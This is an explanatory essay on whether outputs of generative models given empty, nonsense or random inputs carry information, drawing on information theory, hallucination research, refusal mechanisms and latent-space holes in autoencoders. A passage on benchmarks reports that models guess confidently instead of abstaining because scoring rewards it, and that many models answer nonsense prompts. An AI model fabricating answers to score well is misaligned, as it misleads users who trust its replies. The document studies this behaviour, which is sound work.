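# Whether the outputs of generative models on arbitrary inputs carry information

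## What it means for an output to carry information

Generative models, which produce new text, images or other data resembling the examples they learned from, return something fluent or realistic for almost any input, even one with no content. In a comment on *Mapping the semantic void*, mwatkins (2023) prompted a base model (a language model that has learned only to continue text) for a definition of the empty string, and it returned "A person who is a member of a group." That sentence would pass in a dictionary, but it is less clear what anyone should learn from it, and the answer depends on what they want to learn about.

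An output might carry information about the input, about the model and the text it learned from, or about the world outside the computer. It carries information about the input if someone who saw only the output could work out what the prompt contained, or at least rule some prompts out. An output might instead reveal a habit of the model. Perhaps this model produces a phrase about membership of groups whenever a prompt asks for a definition but supplies nothing to define. To carry information about the world, the output has to bear on something that is true or false regardless of the model, such as what a word means to the people who use it or, when a program draws a picture from a brain scan, what the person in the scanner was looking at.

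An output can carry a lot of information in one of these respects and none in the others. People cause confusion when they treat evidence of one as evidence of another. For example, a researcher might show that a model's replies change with the input, and a reader might conclude that the replies are true of the input.

### Models, tokens and latent vectors

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of generative modelling as using a collection of examples to build a model whose new examples appear to come from the same, generally unknown, distribution. This aim does not require a new example to be true or to reflect the input that prompted it.

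*How Generative Models Generate* (Chen, 2026) sorts generative models by how they produce a new sample. Some image generators take a list of random numbers *z*, usually drawn from a simple bell-shaped distribution, and turn it into a complete picture in one pass, *x* = *G*(*z*). Such a list is called a latent vector, and the space of all such lists is the latent space. Diffusion models also start with random noise, but they update it step by step until it becomes a picture. Language models typically build text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it.

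A language model computes with vectors, so it represents each token as a vector, called the token's embedding. GPT-J, the model that mwatkins prompted, has 50,257 tokens, and each embedding is a list of 4,096 numbers.

An arbitrary input, such as noise, a nonsense string or a random vector, is one that somebody chooses without regard to meaning, or one unlike anything in training. An input can meet one of these conditions without the other. A random latent vector has no meaning, but image generators are designed to take one as input. If a language is absent from the training text, a sensible sentence in it is meaningful but still out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.

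### Information as a quantity

The usual measure comes from the engineering of telegraphs and telephones, and it leaves meaning out. Shannon (1957), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, a work first published in 1948, called the semantic aspects of a message "irrelevant to the engineering problem". What counts is that the message is one selected from a set of possible messages. Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, to that work, gives an example with two permitted messages, the full text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes". A sender who picks between them with equal freedom produces one bit, whichever one goes down the wire. With sixteen equally likely messages the figure is four bits, since 2⁴ = 16. More generally, the uncertainty or entropy of a variable *Y* is

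*H*(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*),

which reduces to the logarithm of the number of choices when all are equally likely.

Entropy measures how varied the outputs of a model are. To find out what they have to do with the inputs one needs a second quantity, mutual information:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*).

Here *X* is the input and *Y* is the output. The first term is the uncertainty about the output before the input is known, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*), which is the more useful form for someone who has an output and wants to infer the input. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when *X* and *Y* are independent.

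### Eight inputs

Suppose there are eight equally likely prompts, such as eight nonsense words. Identifying one takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Five imaginary generators, each of which always returns a well-formed definition, illustrate how many of those 3 bits an output can preserve.

| What the generator does | *H*(*Y*) | *H*(*Y*\|*X*) | *I*(*X*;*Y*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns a different definition for each input | 3 | 0 | 3 bits |
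| Returns one definition for four of the inputs and another for the other four | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Returns the same definition for every input | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Draws one of eight definitions at random, whatever the input | 3 | 3 | 0 bits |
| Half the time returns the input's own definition, otherwise draws one of the eight at random | 3 | 2.22 | 0.78 bits |

The constant generator may return a flawless paragraph, but its output still carries no information about the prompt. If eight different strings of gibberish replaced the eight definitions in the top row, the figure would still be 3 bits. Fluency therefore doesn't affect the result, which fits Weaver's remark that sense and nonsense can be equal in information.

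Treating variety as information is the more tempting mistake, because a long list of outputs from the random generator contains the same eight definitions in the same proportions as a list from the perfectly informative one. The two generators differ only in how their outputs are paired with inputs. Weaver describes the same problem in telegraphy, where noise on the line makes the received signal look as if it came from a more varied set of messages. The information added by noise is spurious, and subtracting *H*(*Y*|*X*) removes it.

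The mixed generator is probably closest to what happens in practice. It returns the right definition nine times in sixteen, including correct random draws. Its output carries less information about the input than that of the crude generator, which has only two definitions, because a reader can't tell which of the mixed generator's outputs to trust.

Training can produce something like the zero rows by accident. Chen gives the example of the variational autoencoder, a model in which an encoder turns each image into a latent vector and a decoder turns the vector back into an image. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the encoder when the distribution it returns differs from a fixed reference distribution. If the encoder minimises the penalty by returning the reference distribution for every image, the latent vectors no longer depend on the images, though the decoder still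 produces outputs from them.

A language model at temperature 0 always takes the most probable next token (greedy decoding) and makes no random draws. *H*(*Y*|*X*) is then zero, and any variety across inputs comes from the inputs. However, an output can preserve everything about its input without carrying information about the world. A normalising flow, for example, is an image generator built from reversible steps, so, as Chen explains, one can run it backwards from the finished picture and recover the latent vector exactly. That vector is a list of random numbers, so recovering it reveals nothing about any scene, person or event.

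All these figures describe how the possible inputs and outputs are related, not any single output. To work out what the reply to the empty string reveals about the prompt, one has to know which other prompts would have produced the same reply. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) distinguishes this average from the weight of a single observation, which it measures with the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. For a yes-or-no claim, the average cannot exceed 1 bit, but the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for one observation has no upper limit.

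The formula also works for subjects other than the input. If *X* is the model that produced the output, the formula measures how much information the output carries about which model that was. mwatkins relays a report from someone with access to the GPT-4 base model, who said it gave exactly the same definition of the empty string as GPT-J. If so, the definition carries zero bits about which of those two models produced it. It might still carry information about what they have in common, such as similar training text, if other models would have returned something else.

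### What processing cannot add

Outputs usually pass through several hands. A model turns data into a picture, a second model sharpens it, a third writes the caption. The data-processing inequality sets a limit on what any of this can achieve. Write *W* for the thing one wants to know about, *X* for the data collected from it and *Y* for whatever a program makes of those data. If *Y* depends on *W* only through *X*, then

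*I*(*W*;*Y*) ≤ *I*(*W*;*X*),

and this holds, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, whether the processing is deterministic or random.

The proof is short. One can split the information that *X* and *Y* jointly hold about *W* in two ways:

*I*(*W*;*X*) + *I*(*W*;*Y*|*X*) = *I*(*W*;*Y*) + *I*(*W*;*X*|*Y*).

Once *X* is known, the processed version *Y* adds no information about *W*, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

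In the example of the eight prompts, suppose a far more capable model expands the two-definition generator's output into a long essay, different every time. Each essay still carries at most 1 bit of information about the prompt, because a reader can learn no more from it than which group of four the prompt came from.

Kamitani and Shirakawa apply the inequality to scientific results made with generative AI. Their chain runs from the target (what the result claims to capture) to the primary data, then to the exhibit that an observer sees, such as a reconstructed image, and finally to the judgement that the exhibit looks convincing. Information about the target cannot increase at any step. A sharper image therefore adds no information about the target, and neither does a second model that grades the exhibit using nothing else.

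The argument requires the chain to be intact, but information about the target can bypass the primary data in two ways. The correct answers can leak into the preprocessing or the scoring, or a person who already knows the target can do the selecting. In either case, an exhibit can match the target closely even if the primary data contributed little. Trying many analyses and reporting the best one, without knowing the answers, leaves the chain intact. However, it makes a convincing result more likely even when there is nothing to find, so the judgement is worth less.

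Information can also enter an output through training. Facts about the world shaped the text and images that people collected, those shaped the model's weights (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), and the weights shape every output. A model can therefore correctly complete a sentence about the capital of France even when the prompt contains no evidence of the answer. An output has three possible sources: the input, the weights and any random draws. If the input is noise, anything true of the world in the output came from training or luck. But training can't supply the facts of a particular case that its data never covered. For example, the weights don't contain what one volunteer saw in a scanner on one afternoon, so the brain recording is the only legitimate source of that information in the reconstructed picture.

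### Information that a reader can extract

Shannon's measure of information doesn't depend on how much computation a reader needs to extract that information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with intercepted encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but an actual reader without the key can learn almost nothing from them.

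Their remedy is to fix a set *V* of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. In the letters used above, the usable information that an output *Y* provides about *W* is

*I_V*(*Y*→*W*) = *H_V*(*W*) − *H_V*(*W*|*Y*).

Here *H_V*(*W*|*Y*) is the lowest average of −log₂ *p* that any method in *V* can reach when given *Y*, where *p* is the probability the method assigns to the true value of *W*. *H_V*(*W*) is the lowest average any method in *V* can reach without *Y*. If *V* contains every possible method, the difference *H_V*(*W*) − *H_V*(*W*|*Y*) is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller *V*, the difference is no longer symmetric in *W* and *Y*, because some functions are easy to compute but very hard to invert.

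A sixth generator could encrypt each prompt and print the result. Its output would carry the full 3 bits about which of eight prompts went in. With only eight prompts, a reader could make a table matching each code to its prompt. A language model accepts far too many prompts for such a table, so the output would still carry the information, but it would be useless to anybody without the key.

Xu and colleagues write that computation can create usable information, in violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says instead that extracting features from data makes existing information more usable but creates none, so there is no violation. The disagreement is mostly about wording. The inequality is a theorem about Shannon information and still holds, but processing can increase usable information, as decryption does. For arbitrary inputs, the most important point is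 that both measures are zero when output and subject are independent, as Xu and colleagues prove for usable information. No reader can therefore extract anything about the prompt from the output of the generator that draws its definitions at random.

They also prove that usable information is never negative if the reader can always disregard the output and predict as before, a condition they call optional ignorance. This holds on average, for a reader who makes the best use of the methods available, but a single output can still make a prediction worse. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes the corresponding measure for one instance, which is negative when a model would have predicted better by ignoring its input. If a realistic picture leads a reader to lower the probability of the truth from one half to one quarter, the picture carried minus 1 bit of usable information. People who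 cannot help believing a fluent answer do not meet the optional ignorance condition, so for them even the average could be negative.

What outputs reveal about a model also depends on the observer's computing power. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the result of running simple deterministic rules for 48 steps on a row of 64 cells. The models learned one rule's patterns almost at once, made no progress on another's, and kept extracting structure from a third's as training continued. All three rules are short. An observer with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from watching them run, but a limited observer can find regularities in the third rule's output that were not apparent from the rule itself.

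Anyone with a copy of GPT-J's weights already has, in Shannon's sense, all the information about the model that prompting it could reveal, but hardly any of it is legible in that form. Prompting the model with an empty string may express some of that information as a readable sentence, though it adds nothing to what is in the weights.

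## Why a generative model produces an output for every input

GPT-J returns a definition of the empty string because no step between the prompt and the output allows it to return nothing. A language model also produces an output when asked to define a nonsense string such as "xqvrrt", which presumably appears nowhere in its training text. Ordinary software might report an error, but a language model can process this string in the same way as any English word.

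### From a nonsense string to a token

A computer stores text as a sequence of bytes, each with 256 possible values. GPT-J's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, works on bytes. Its 50,257 tokens consist of one for each possible byte, 50,000 longer ones made by merging common sequences, and one that marks the end of a document. A common word usually takes a single token. "xqvrrt" breaks into shorter pieces, and in the worst case a string breaks into single bytes, so the tokeniser can split any string. An empty string adds no tokens, and the model then processes only the surrounding words.

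The network passes the tokens' embeddings through a series of layers. Before the main calculations in a layer, it rescales each vector by layer normalisation. For a vector *x* with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the *i*-th entry becomes

LN(*x*)_*i* = *γ_i* (*x_i* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + *ε*) + *β_i*.

The network learns *γ* and *β* in training, and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero when all the entries are equal. If we ignore these three, (1, 2, 3) and (1000, 2000, 3000) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22). In GPT-J, where the vectors have 4,096 entries, the rescaled vector has length √4096 = 64, whatever its original length. A vector far longer than any in training therefore enters the next calculation at the usual length, although its direction may still be new.

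The layers also contain attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A head takes a weighted average over those positions, with weights that sum to 1. If a head has learned to fetch facts about the word being defined and there are no such facts, its weights over those positions must still sum to 1.

At the end the network computes a score *z* for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

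*p_i* = exp(*z_i*) / Σ_*j* exp(*z_j*).

The exponential of any number is positive, so every token receives some probability, and dividing by the sum makes the total 1. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of (2, 1, 0) and (−98, −99, −100) give the same probabilities, so low scores for every token can't indicate that none of them fits.

Finally, a decoding rule picks a token. A blank reply is possible, but only if the end-of-document token comes first, ahead of 50,256 others.

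An untrained network with random weights goes through the same steps as a trained one and outputs a jumble of tokens. A model therefore always produces an output because of its architecture, and training makes that output usually fluent.

### What greedy decoding leaves out

A model with a vocabulary of three tokens might receive two prompts, one that it has plenty of evidence about and one that it has almost none about.

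| Scores | Probabilities | Entropy | Greedy decoding prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.20 bits | the first token |
| 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 0.337, 0.333, 0.330 | 1.58 bits | the first token |

In the second row, the model gives the three options almost equal probability. The entropy is within a ten-thousandth of a bit of the maximum, log₂ 3. Greedy decoding still outputs the same token in both rows, so a reader who sees only the text can't tell which distribution produced it.

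Drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities would reveal the difference after enough repetitions, because the first token would appear about 67% of the time in one case and 34% in the other. These percentages depend on the temperature, the number by which the program divides the scores before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.01, the scores (0.02, 0.01, 0) become (2, 1, 0), so the first token would appear about 67% of the time even though the original scores were nearly equal.

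In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January (reading the replies as day and month), while the true date is in autumn. Any one of these answers looks like a fact that somebody looked up, until the question is asked again and the model gives a different date.

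### How near-arbitrary choices become a specific sentence

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so it falls quickly as the sentence gets longer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the ten tokens of "A person who is a member of a group." have probabilities of 0.3, 0.1, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.95, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and that each is the most probable token at its step. The model then gives the whole sentence a probability of about 1 in 87,000, but greedy decoding still produces it every time because it always picks the most probable next token.

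In this example "person" is the most likely word, with a probability of only 0.1. The probabilities of words that would begin the definition of an object, such as "small", "round", "piece" or "device", might add up to 0.6, but if none of them exceeds 0.09, the printed definition will be about a person. This would mislead a reader, since the model assigns most of its probability to definitions of things that aren't people.

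Greedy decoding may not find the most probable sentence. If "A" has a probability of 0.4 and its best continuation has a probability of 0.2, the resulting sentence has a probability of 0.08. A sentence that starts with "The" at 0.35 and continues at 0.9 has a probability of 0.315, but greedy decoding discards it at the first word because "A" is more probable than "The".

The sentence grows more specific because each word restricts what can follow. After "a member of the", grammar and common usage leave mainly the names of institutions, and one of them has to score highest. A definition can therefore name a particular organisation even though nothing in the prompt suggested it. The nonsense string also matters less as the sentence gets longer, because by the eighth word most of the recent text is ordinary English produced by the model, which learned to continue such text.

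Kalai and colleagues trace errors to fitting a distribution of text at all. They disagree with people who blame invented answers on a badly chosen opening that has no good continuation. They note that any distribution over text implies a distribution of continuations for every opening to which it gives positive probability. Since softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, a trained model has continuations for every opening, including ones that nobody has ever written. The training data don't directly show what should follow those openings, so the continuations depend on weights that were fitted to other text.

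### Images

Image generators also produce an output for any input of the right size. A decoder takes a list of numbers, called a latent vector, multiplies it by weights, adds constants and applies simple functions, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. These operations work on any ordinary number. The last operation often squeezes each result into the range of pixel brightness, so any latent vector of the right length becomes a picture. How realistic the picture looks depends on where the vector lies in latent space.

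In a diffusion model, a network called the denoiser takes a grid of numbers and a noise level and returns an estimate of the noise in that grid. A program subtracts part of the estimate from the grid, then repeats both steps a number of times fixed in advance. When the starting grid is pure noise, it contains no picture to recover. The denoiser still returns an estimate, and repeated subtraction pushes the grid towards something that resembles the training images.

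### Abstention has to be learned

A language model can decline to answer, but "I don't know" is itself a string of tokens, and the model outputs it only if it is selected over the alternatives. A base model should write it roughly as often as people did in similar contexts, so almost never in a dictionary entry.

Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors but fail to model text. They prove a lower bound on a base model's errors that holds even if the training data contain no errors. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a well-calibrated base model should invent at least as large a share of its answers as the share of those facts that appear only once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, at least 20% of the birthdays the model produces should be invented.

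To abstain selectively, a model needs some internal signal that an input is unfamiliar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found one in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They analysed the model's activations, the vectors it computes at each layer, with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

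Some directions were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four categories. In the 2-billion-parameter model, this separation was strongest around layer 9. The direction for unknown entities was active for the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and for a film called "20 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these directions affect what the model does. When they added the unknown-entity direction to the chat version's activations, it refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they altered the weights so that no layer could write along that direction, refusals fell sharply. Adding the known-entity direction made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously refused to answer questions about. The added vectors were about twice as large as the activations, so the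 removal experiment is better evidence of what the direction does in ordinary use. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The autoencoders were trained on the activations of the base model, which had not been taught to refuse. It seems that the base model already distinguished familiar from unfamiliar names, and that later training connected this distinction to refusal.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. According to the summary in *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, they found that the model refuses by default and that features for known entities suppress the refusal. If so, "xqvrrt" should get a refusal because it activates no such features. The danger is with half-familiar inputs, where, according to VentureBeat's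 *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the model recognises an entity but lacks specific knowledge about it. Recognition doesn't guarantee correct knowledge either. In the follow-up experiments on Gemma, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic, and steering the entity features worked on that wrong answer too.

### Exams that reward guessing

Even if models can learn to abstain, they often guess instead, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to how models are tested. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined graded answers this way.

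They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. The expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *p* > *t*. With *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and a guess with an even chance of being right loses 4 points on average.

The arithmetic is correct, but it only establishes the best strategy for a test-taker who wants a high score. Kalai and colleagues also claim that models keep guessing because developers pursue such scores. This is plausible, but they support it with a survey of benchmarks rather than by training a model under different scoring. The argument also can't explain why base models give definitions for empty strings, because those models have had no training aimed at exam scores.

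Models differ greatly in how often they push back on nonsense. Arena, an organisation that compares AI models, describes results from BullshitBench v2, Peter Gostev's set of 100 questions that combine real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics in ways that make no sense. Across 88 model configurations, the rate of clear pushback ranged from 2% for GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each reached 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. The newest of these models date from early 2026. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, models from every developer accepted nonsense at least half the time.

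Model size explains only part of the range, since DeepSeek V3.2 reached 13% with 685 billion parameters. Extra reasoning didn't reliably improve detection, and in several model families it made detection worse. Arena suggests that training a model to solve problems encourages it to construct an answer instead of examining the question. Both findings fit the view that abstention depends on specific training.

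The exact percentages are less reliable. Three language models graded the replies and agreed about 80% of the time. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also received the highest score. *BullshitBench v2*, an independent critique also published under that title, argues that the benchmark doesn't separate detecting nonsense from refusing bluntly. A model that notices the problem but still tries to help gets a lower score.

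### Hidden states that identify the prompt

Very different prompts can lead to the same printed text, but inside the network they almost never coincide. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove this for the standard kind of language model. Write **r**(*s*; *θ*) for the final vector that a model with weights *θ* computes at the last position of a prompt *s*. This is the vector from which it calculates the scores for the next token. If the weights start at random and then go through any finite number of ordinary training steps, then with probability 1

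*s* ≠ *s*′ implies **r**(*s*; *θ*) ≠ **r**(*s*′; *θ*).

A function with this property is injective, meaning that no two inputs share an output. The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' vectors as a function of the weights. The network consists of smooth operations such as exponentials and products, so this function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, where a random draw from a continuous distribution has no chance of landing. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights for which the two vectors differ, which rules out the first possibility. They then show that a training step can't map a region of positive volume into a set of measure zero, so training preserves injectivity.

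The theorem holds even though layer normalisation turns (1, 2, 3) and (1000, 2000, 3000) into the same vector, because it covers only prompts made of tokens. There are finitely many of these up to a given length. They occupy isolated points in a continuous space, and with random weights two of those points have no chance of being mapped to the same vector. The theorem therefore applies to the string "xqvrrt" but not to a random vector inserted in place of an embedding, which could be any of infinitely many. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes a similar distinction, calling language models invertible only if their inputs are restricted.

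Nikolaou and colleagues also tested six real models, comparing about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each, and found no collisions. They then wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the vectors at every position of one layer, by trying candidate tokens at each position until the resulting vector matches. In GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly. Each prompt was 20 tokens long, and about a tenth were random sequences of tokens. A prompt can in principle be recovered from the last vector alone, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

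The printed answer may still carry little information about the prompt, because decoding discards most of what is in the last vector. Identifying a prompt of 20 random tokens from GPT-J's vocabulary takes 20 × log₂ 50,257, or about 312 bits. The last vector almost surely determines the whole prompt, but the first printed token can carry at most 15.6 bits. In practice it may carry none, if the model picks the same token for every prompt of that kind. A longer reply could preserve more, and researchers have had some success in reconstructing prompts from replies, but Nikolaou and colleagues note that these reconstructions are only approximate.

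Even a perfect record of the prompt would contain no information about what the prompt means. The theorem holds even for an untrained network with random weights. The vectors of such a network identify "xqvrrt" as reliably as those of a trained model, although the network has not learned any words. If a trained model prints a definition of "xqvrrt", the uniqueness of the underlying vector is therefore no evidence that the model associates any meaning with the string.

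## How image generators treat noise and unused latent regions

A random vector is ordinary input for an image generator if it resembles the vectors the generator received in training. People can easily misjudge this resemblance when the vectors have hundreds of dimensions.

### Random vectors lie in a thin shell

Many image generators take a latent vector *z* with *d* entries, each an independent draw from the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared length of the vector, or squared norm, is

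‖*z*‖² = *z*₁² + *z*₂² + … + *z_d*².

Each squared entry averages 1. Its variance is the average of *z_i*⁴ minus 1, which is 3 − 1 = 2. The squared norm is the sum of *d* independent squared entries, so it has mean *d* and variance 2*d*.

For a latent vector with 512 independent standard normal entries, a common size, the squared norm averages 512 with a standard deviation of √1024 = 32. The norm is therefore about √512 ≈ 22.6. A small change in the squared norm changes the norm by about that amount divided by twice the norm, so the norm has a standard deviation of about 32/45.3 ≈ 0.7. This standard deviation stays near 0.7 for any large dimension *d*, while the typical norm grows with *d*, so nearly all draws lie in a shell that is thin compared with its radius.

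The probability density is proportional to exp(−‖*z*‖²/2), so it is highest at the origin, but draws almost never land near the origin because the region around it has so little volume. The volume available at distance *r* grows as *r*⁵¹¹, and the product of *r*⁵¹¹ and exp(−*r*²/2) peaks at *r* = √511, or about 22.6.

The average of two draws is far from the shell. Each entry of this midpoint has variance ½, so its norm is about √256 = 16, more than nine standard deviations below the usual value. The chance that a single draw has a norm of 16 or less is below 1 in 10²¹, so no generator has been trained on such a vector. Yet the density at the midpoint is about *e*¹²⁸ times that at a typical draw, so anyone judging by density alone would call the midpoint more normal.

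### Moving between two pictures

People compute midpoints because they want to turn one generated picture gradually into another. A straight line between the two latent vectors passes through the sparsely used interior, where the decoder may return washed-out or distorted pictures. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, recommended following an arc instead. With *Ω* for the angle between vectors *a* and *b*, spherical interpolation gives

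*z*(*t*) = [sin((1 − *t*)*Ω*)/sin *Ω*] *a* + [sin(*tΩ*)/sin *Ω*] *b*,

as *t* runs from 0 to 1. Two random vectors in 512 dimensions are almost perpendicular, because the cosine of the angle between them has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.044. Halfway along the arc, each vector therefore has a weight of about 0.71 instead of 0.5, and the norm stays near 22.6.

The choice of path between two latent vectors matters less in some generators. StyleGAN, a widely used face generator, rescales every latent vector to a fixed length before using it, much as layer normalisation does inside a language model. The midpoints of the straight line and the arc point in the same direction, so they produce the same picture.

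An image generator's network is continuous, so small steps in latent space between two faces produce small changes in the picture. The intermediate faces should also be as realistic as any other sample, because each point on the arc between the endpoints has roughly the same distribution as a fresh random draw. A smooth sequence of realistic faces is therefore not evidence that the generator has worked out what lies between two people. A face from the middle doesn't reveal anything about an actual person, and a different generator could produce quite different faces between the same two endpoints.

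### Holes in the latent space of an autoencoder

A latent vector of the right length can still fall in a region that training never covered. This happens in variational autoencoders, the encoder–decoder models from the first section. The encoder returns a distribution *q*(*z*|*x*) for each image *x*, in effect a small cloud of latent vectors, and training maximises

E[log *p*(*x*|*z*)] − KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)),

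averaged over the training images. The first term is the reward for accurate reconstruction, and the second is the penalty for departing from the reference distribution, or prior, *p*(*z*), which is usually the standard Gaussian. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(*q*/*p*) over draws from *q*, which is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

To make a new picture, a user draws *z* from the prior and decodes it. The decoder, however, learned from vectors in the encoder's clouds. The average of all those clouds,

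*q*(*z*) = (1/*N*) Σ_*n* *q*(*z*|*x_n*),

is called the aggregate posterior. If it differs from the prior, some of the vectors that users draw will be out-of-distribution for the decoder. De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2024), in *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models*, demonstrate this with a toy dataset of five clusters of points. Between the encoded clusters there are gaps, and the prior assigns high density to some of them.

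These gaps are known as prior holes. Sinha, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *D2C*, give a formal definition. Take two numbers between 0 and 1, with *ε* smaller than *δ*. The aggregate posterior *q* has an (*ε*, *δ*)-prior hole if there is a region *S* of latent space for which

∫_*S* *p*(*z*) d*z* ≥ *δ* and ∫_*S* *q*(*z*) d*z* ≤ *ε*.

For example, if *δ* is 0.2 and *ε* is one in a million, at least a fifth of the vectors users draw come from a region that contains at most a millionth of the encoded data.

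Sinha and colleagues prove that training the distribution of encoded data to be close to the prior, by the usual measures, isn't enough to remove holes. They take a one-dimensional Gaussian prior, trim its tails and cut the rest into strips of equal probability. The encoded data occupy every other strip, so at least 49% of draws from the prior land where there are no data.

In the occupied strips *q* is about twice *p*, so the KL divergence is only about log 2, or one bit. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It can be made arbitrarily small by using thinner strips, because each empty strip only has to receive probability from its neighbour.

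Sinha and colleagues compare log 2, about 0.69 nats, with the roughly 2,810 nats reported for NVAE, a large image autoencoder. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.) The two figures are probably not directly comparable, because the NVAE figure appears to be the training penalty, which also includes the information that latent vectors carry about individual images. The very thin strips are also less harmful than the definition suggests. A decoder is continuous, so a vector in a narrow empty strip should produce nearly the same picture as its neighbours in the occupied strips. The theorem proves that holes can exist even when the divergence is low, but a hole has to be fairly wide to spoil a picture.

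### What comes out of the holes

Real autoencoders have unused latent regions, or holes, large enough to affect their outputs. *A Contrastive Learning Approach for Training Variational Autoencoder Priors* (Aneja, Schwing and colleagues, 2020) reports that vectors from these holes decode to corrupted images. In text models, they decode to sentences with broken syntax or odd meanings, according to *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2022).

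In *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders*, Bauer and Mnih (2019) trained a small network to filter draws from the prior. The network gives each latent vector an acceptance probability, which is low where the prior has much more density than the aggregate posterior. They ranked 10,000 draws from an autoencoder trained on handwritten digits. Vectors with acceptance probabilities near 1 decoded to clean digits, and those below 10⁻¹⁰ decoded to poor ones. The network's only input was the latent vector, so the vector's position alone predicted which pictures would look bad.

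In one version, the filter accepted only 2 draws in a million. Bauer and Mnih point out that multiplying all the acceptance probabilities by a constant can change this rate greatly without changing the distribution of accepted vectors. The rate therefore doesn't measure how much of the latent space the data occupy. When Bauer and Mnih made the sampler accept the hundredth candidate if it had rejected the first 99, the acceptance rate among those first 99 rose to about 1.4%, and the model fitted new digits almost as well.

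Another of their experiments gives a better indication of the mismatch. They added the filter to a finished autoencoder without changing its encoder or decoder, and the average penalty fell from 25.8 to 24.1 nats. Since the encoder was the same, the latent vectors carried as much information about the images as before, so the whole reduction came from a better match between prior and data. The original mismatch was therefore at least 1.7 nats.

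Aneja and colleagues found the holes with a classifier. They trained it to distinguish vectors in the encoder's clouds from vectors drawn from the prior. If *D*(*z*) is the probability that an ideal classifier assigns to the encoder, then

*q*(*z*)/*p*(*z*) = *D*(*z*)/(1 − *D*(*z*)).

This is a likelihood ratio, and a value far below 1 marks a hole.

On a dataset of celebrity faces, Aneja and colleagues used this ratio to select better draws and measured the results by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower scores are better. Ordinary draws from the prior scored 48.1 (a figure they took from earlier work), selected draws scored 41.3, and reconstructions of real images scored 36.0. The reconstruction score doesn't depend on the prior, because the latent vectors come from the encoder. Holes therefore seem to account for about 12 of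 the 48 points, and decoder defects such as blur contribute to the rest.

Dutta, Amballa and colleagues (2025) tried to close the gap with a learned prior in *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs*. They report that it lowered the FID from 48.7 to 35.9 on the same kind of faces and from 108.6 to 76.4 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. At 76.4, the CIFAR-10 samples are still easy to tell from photographs.

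### Realistic samples from an empty latent

An autoencoder can avoid holes in a way that defeats its purpose. The average training penalty splits into two parts, as Bauer and Mnih explain:

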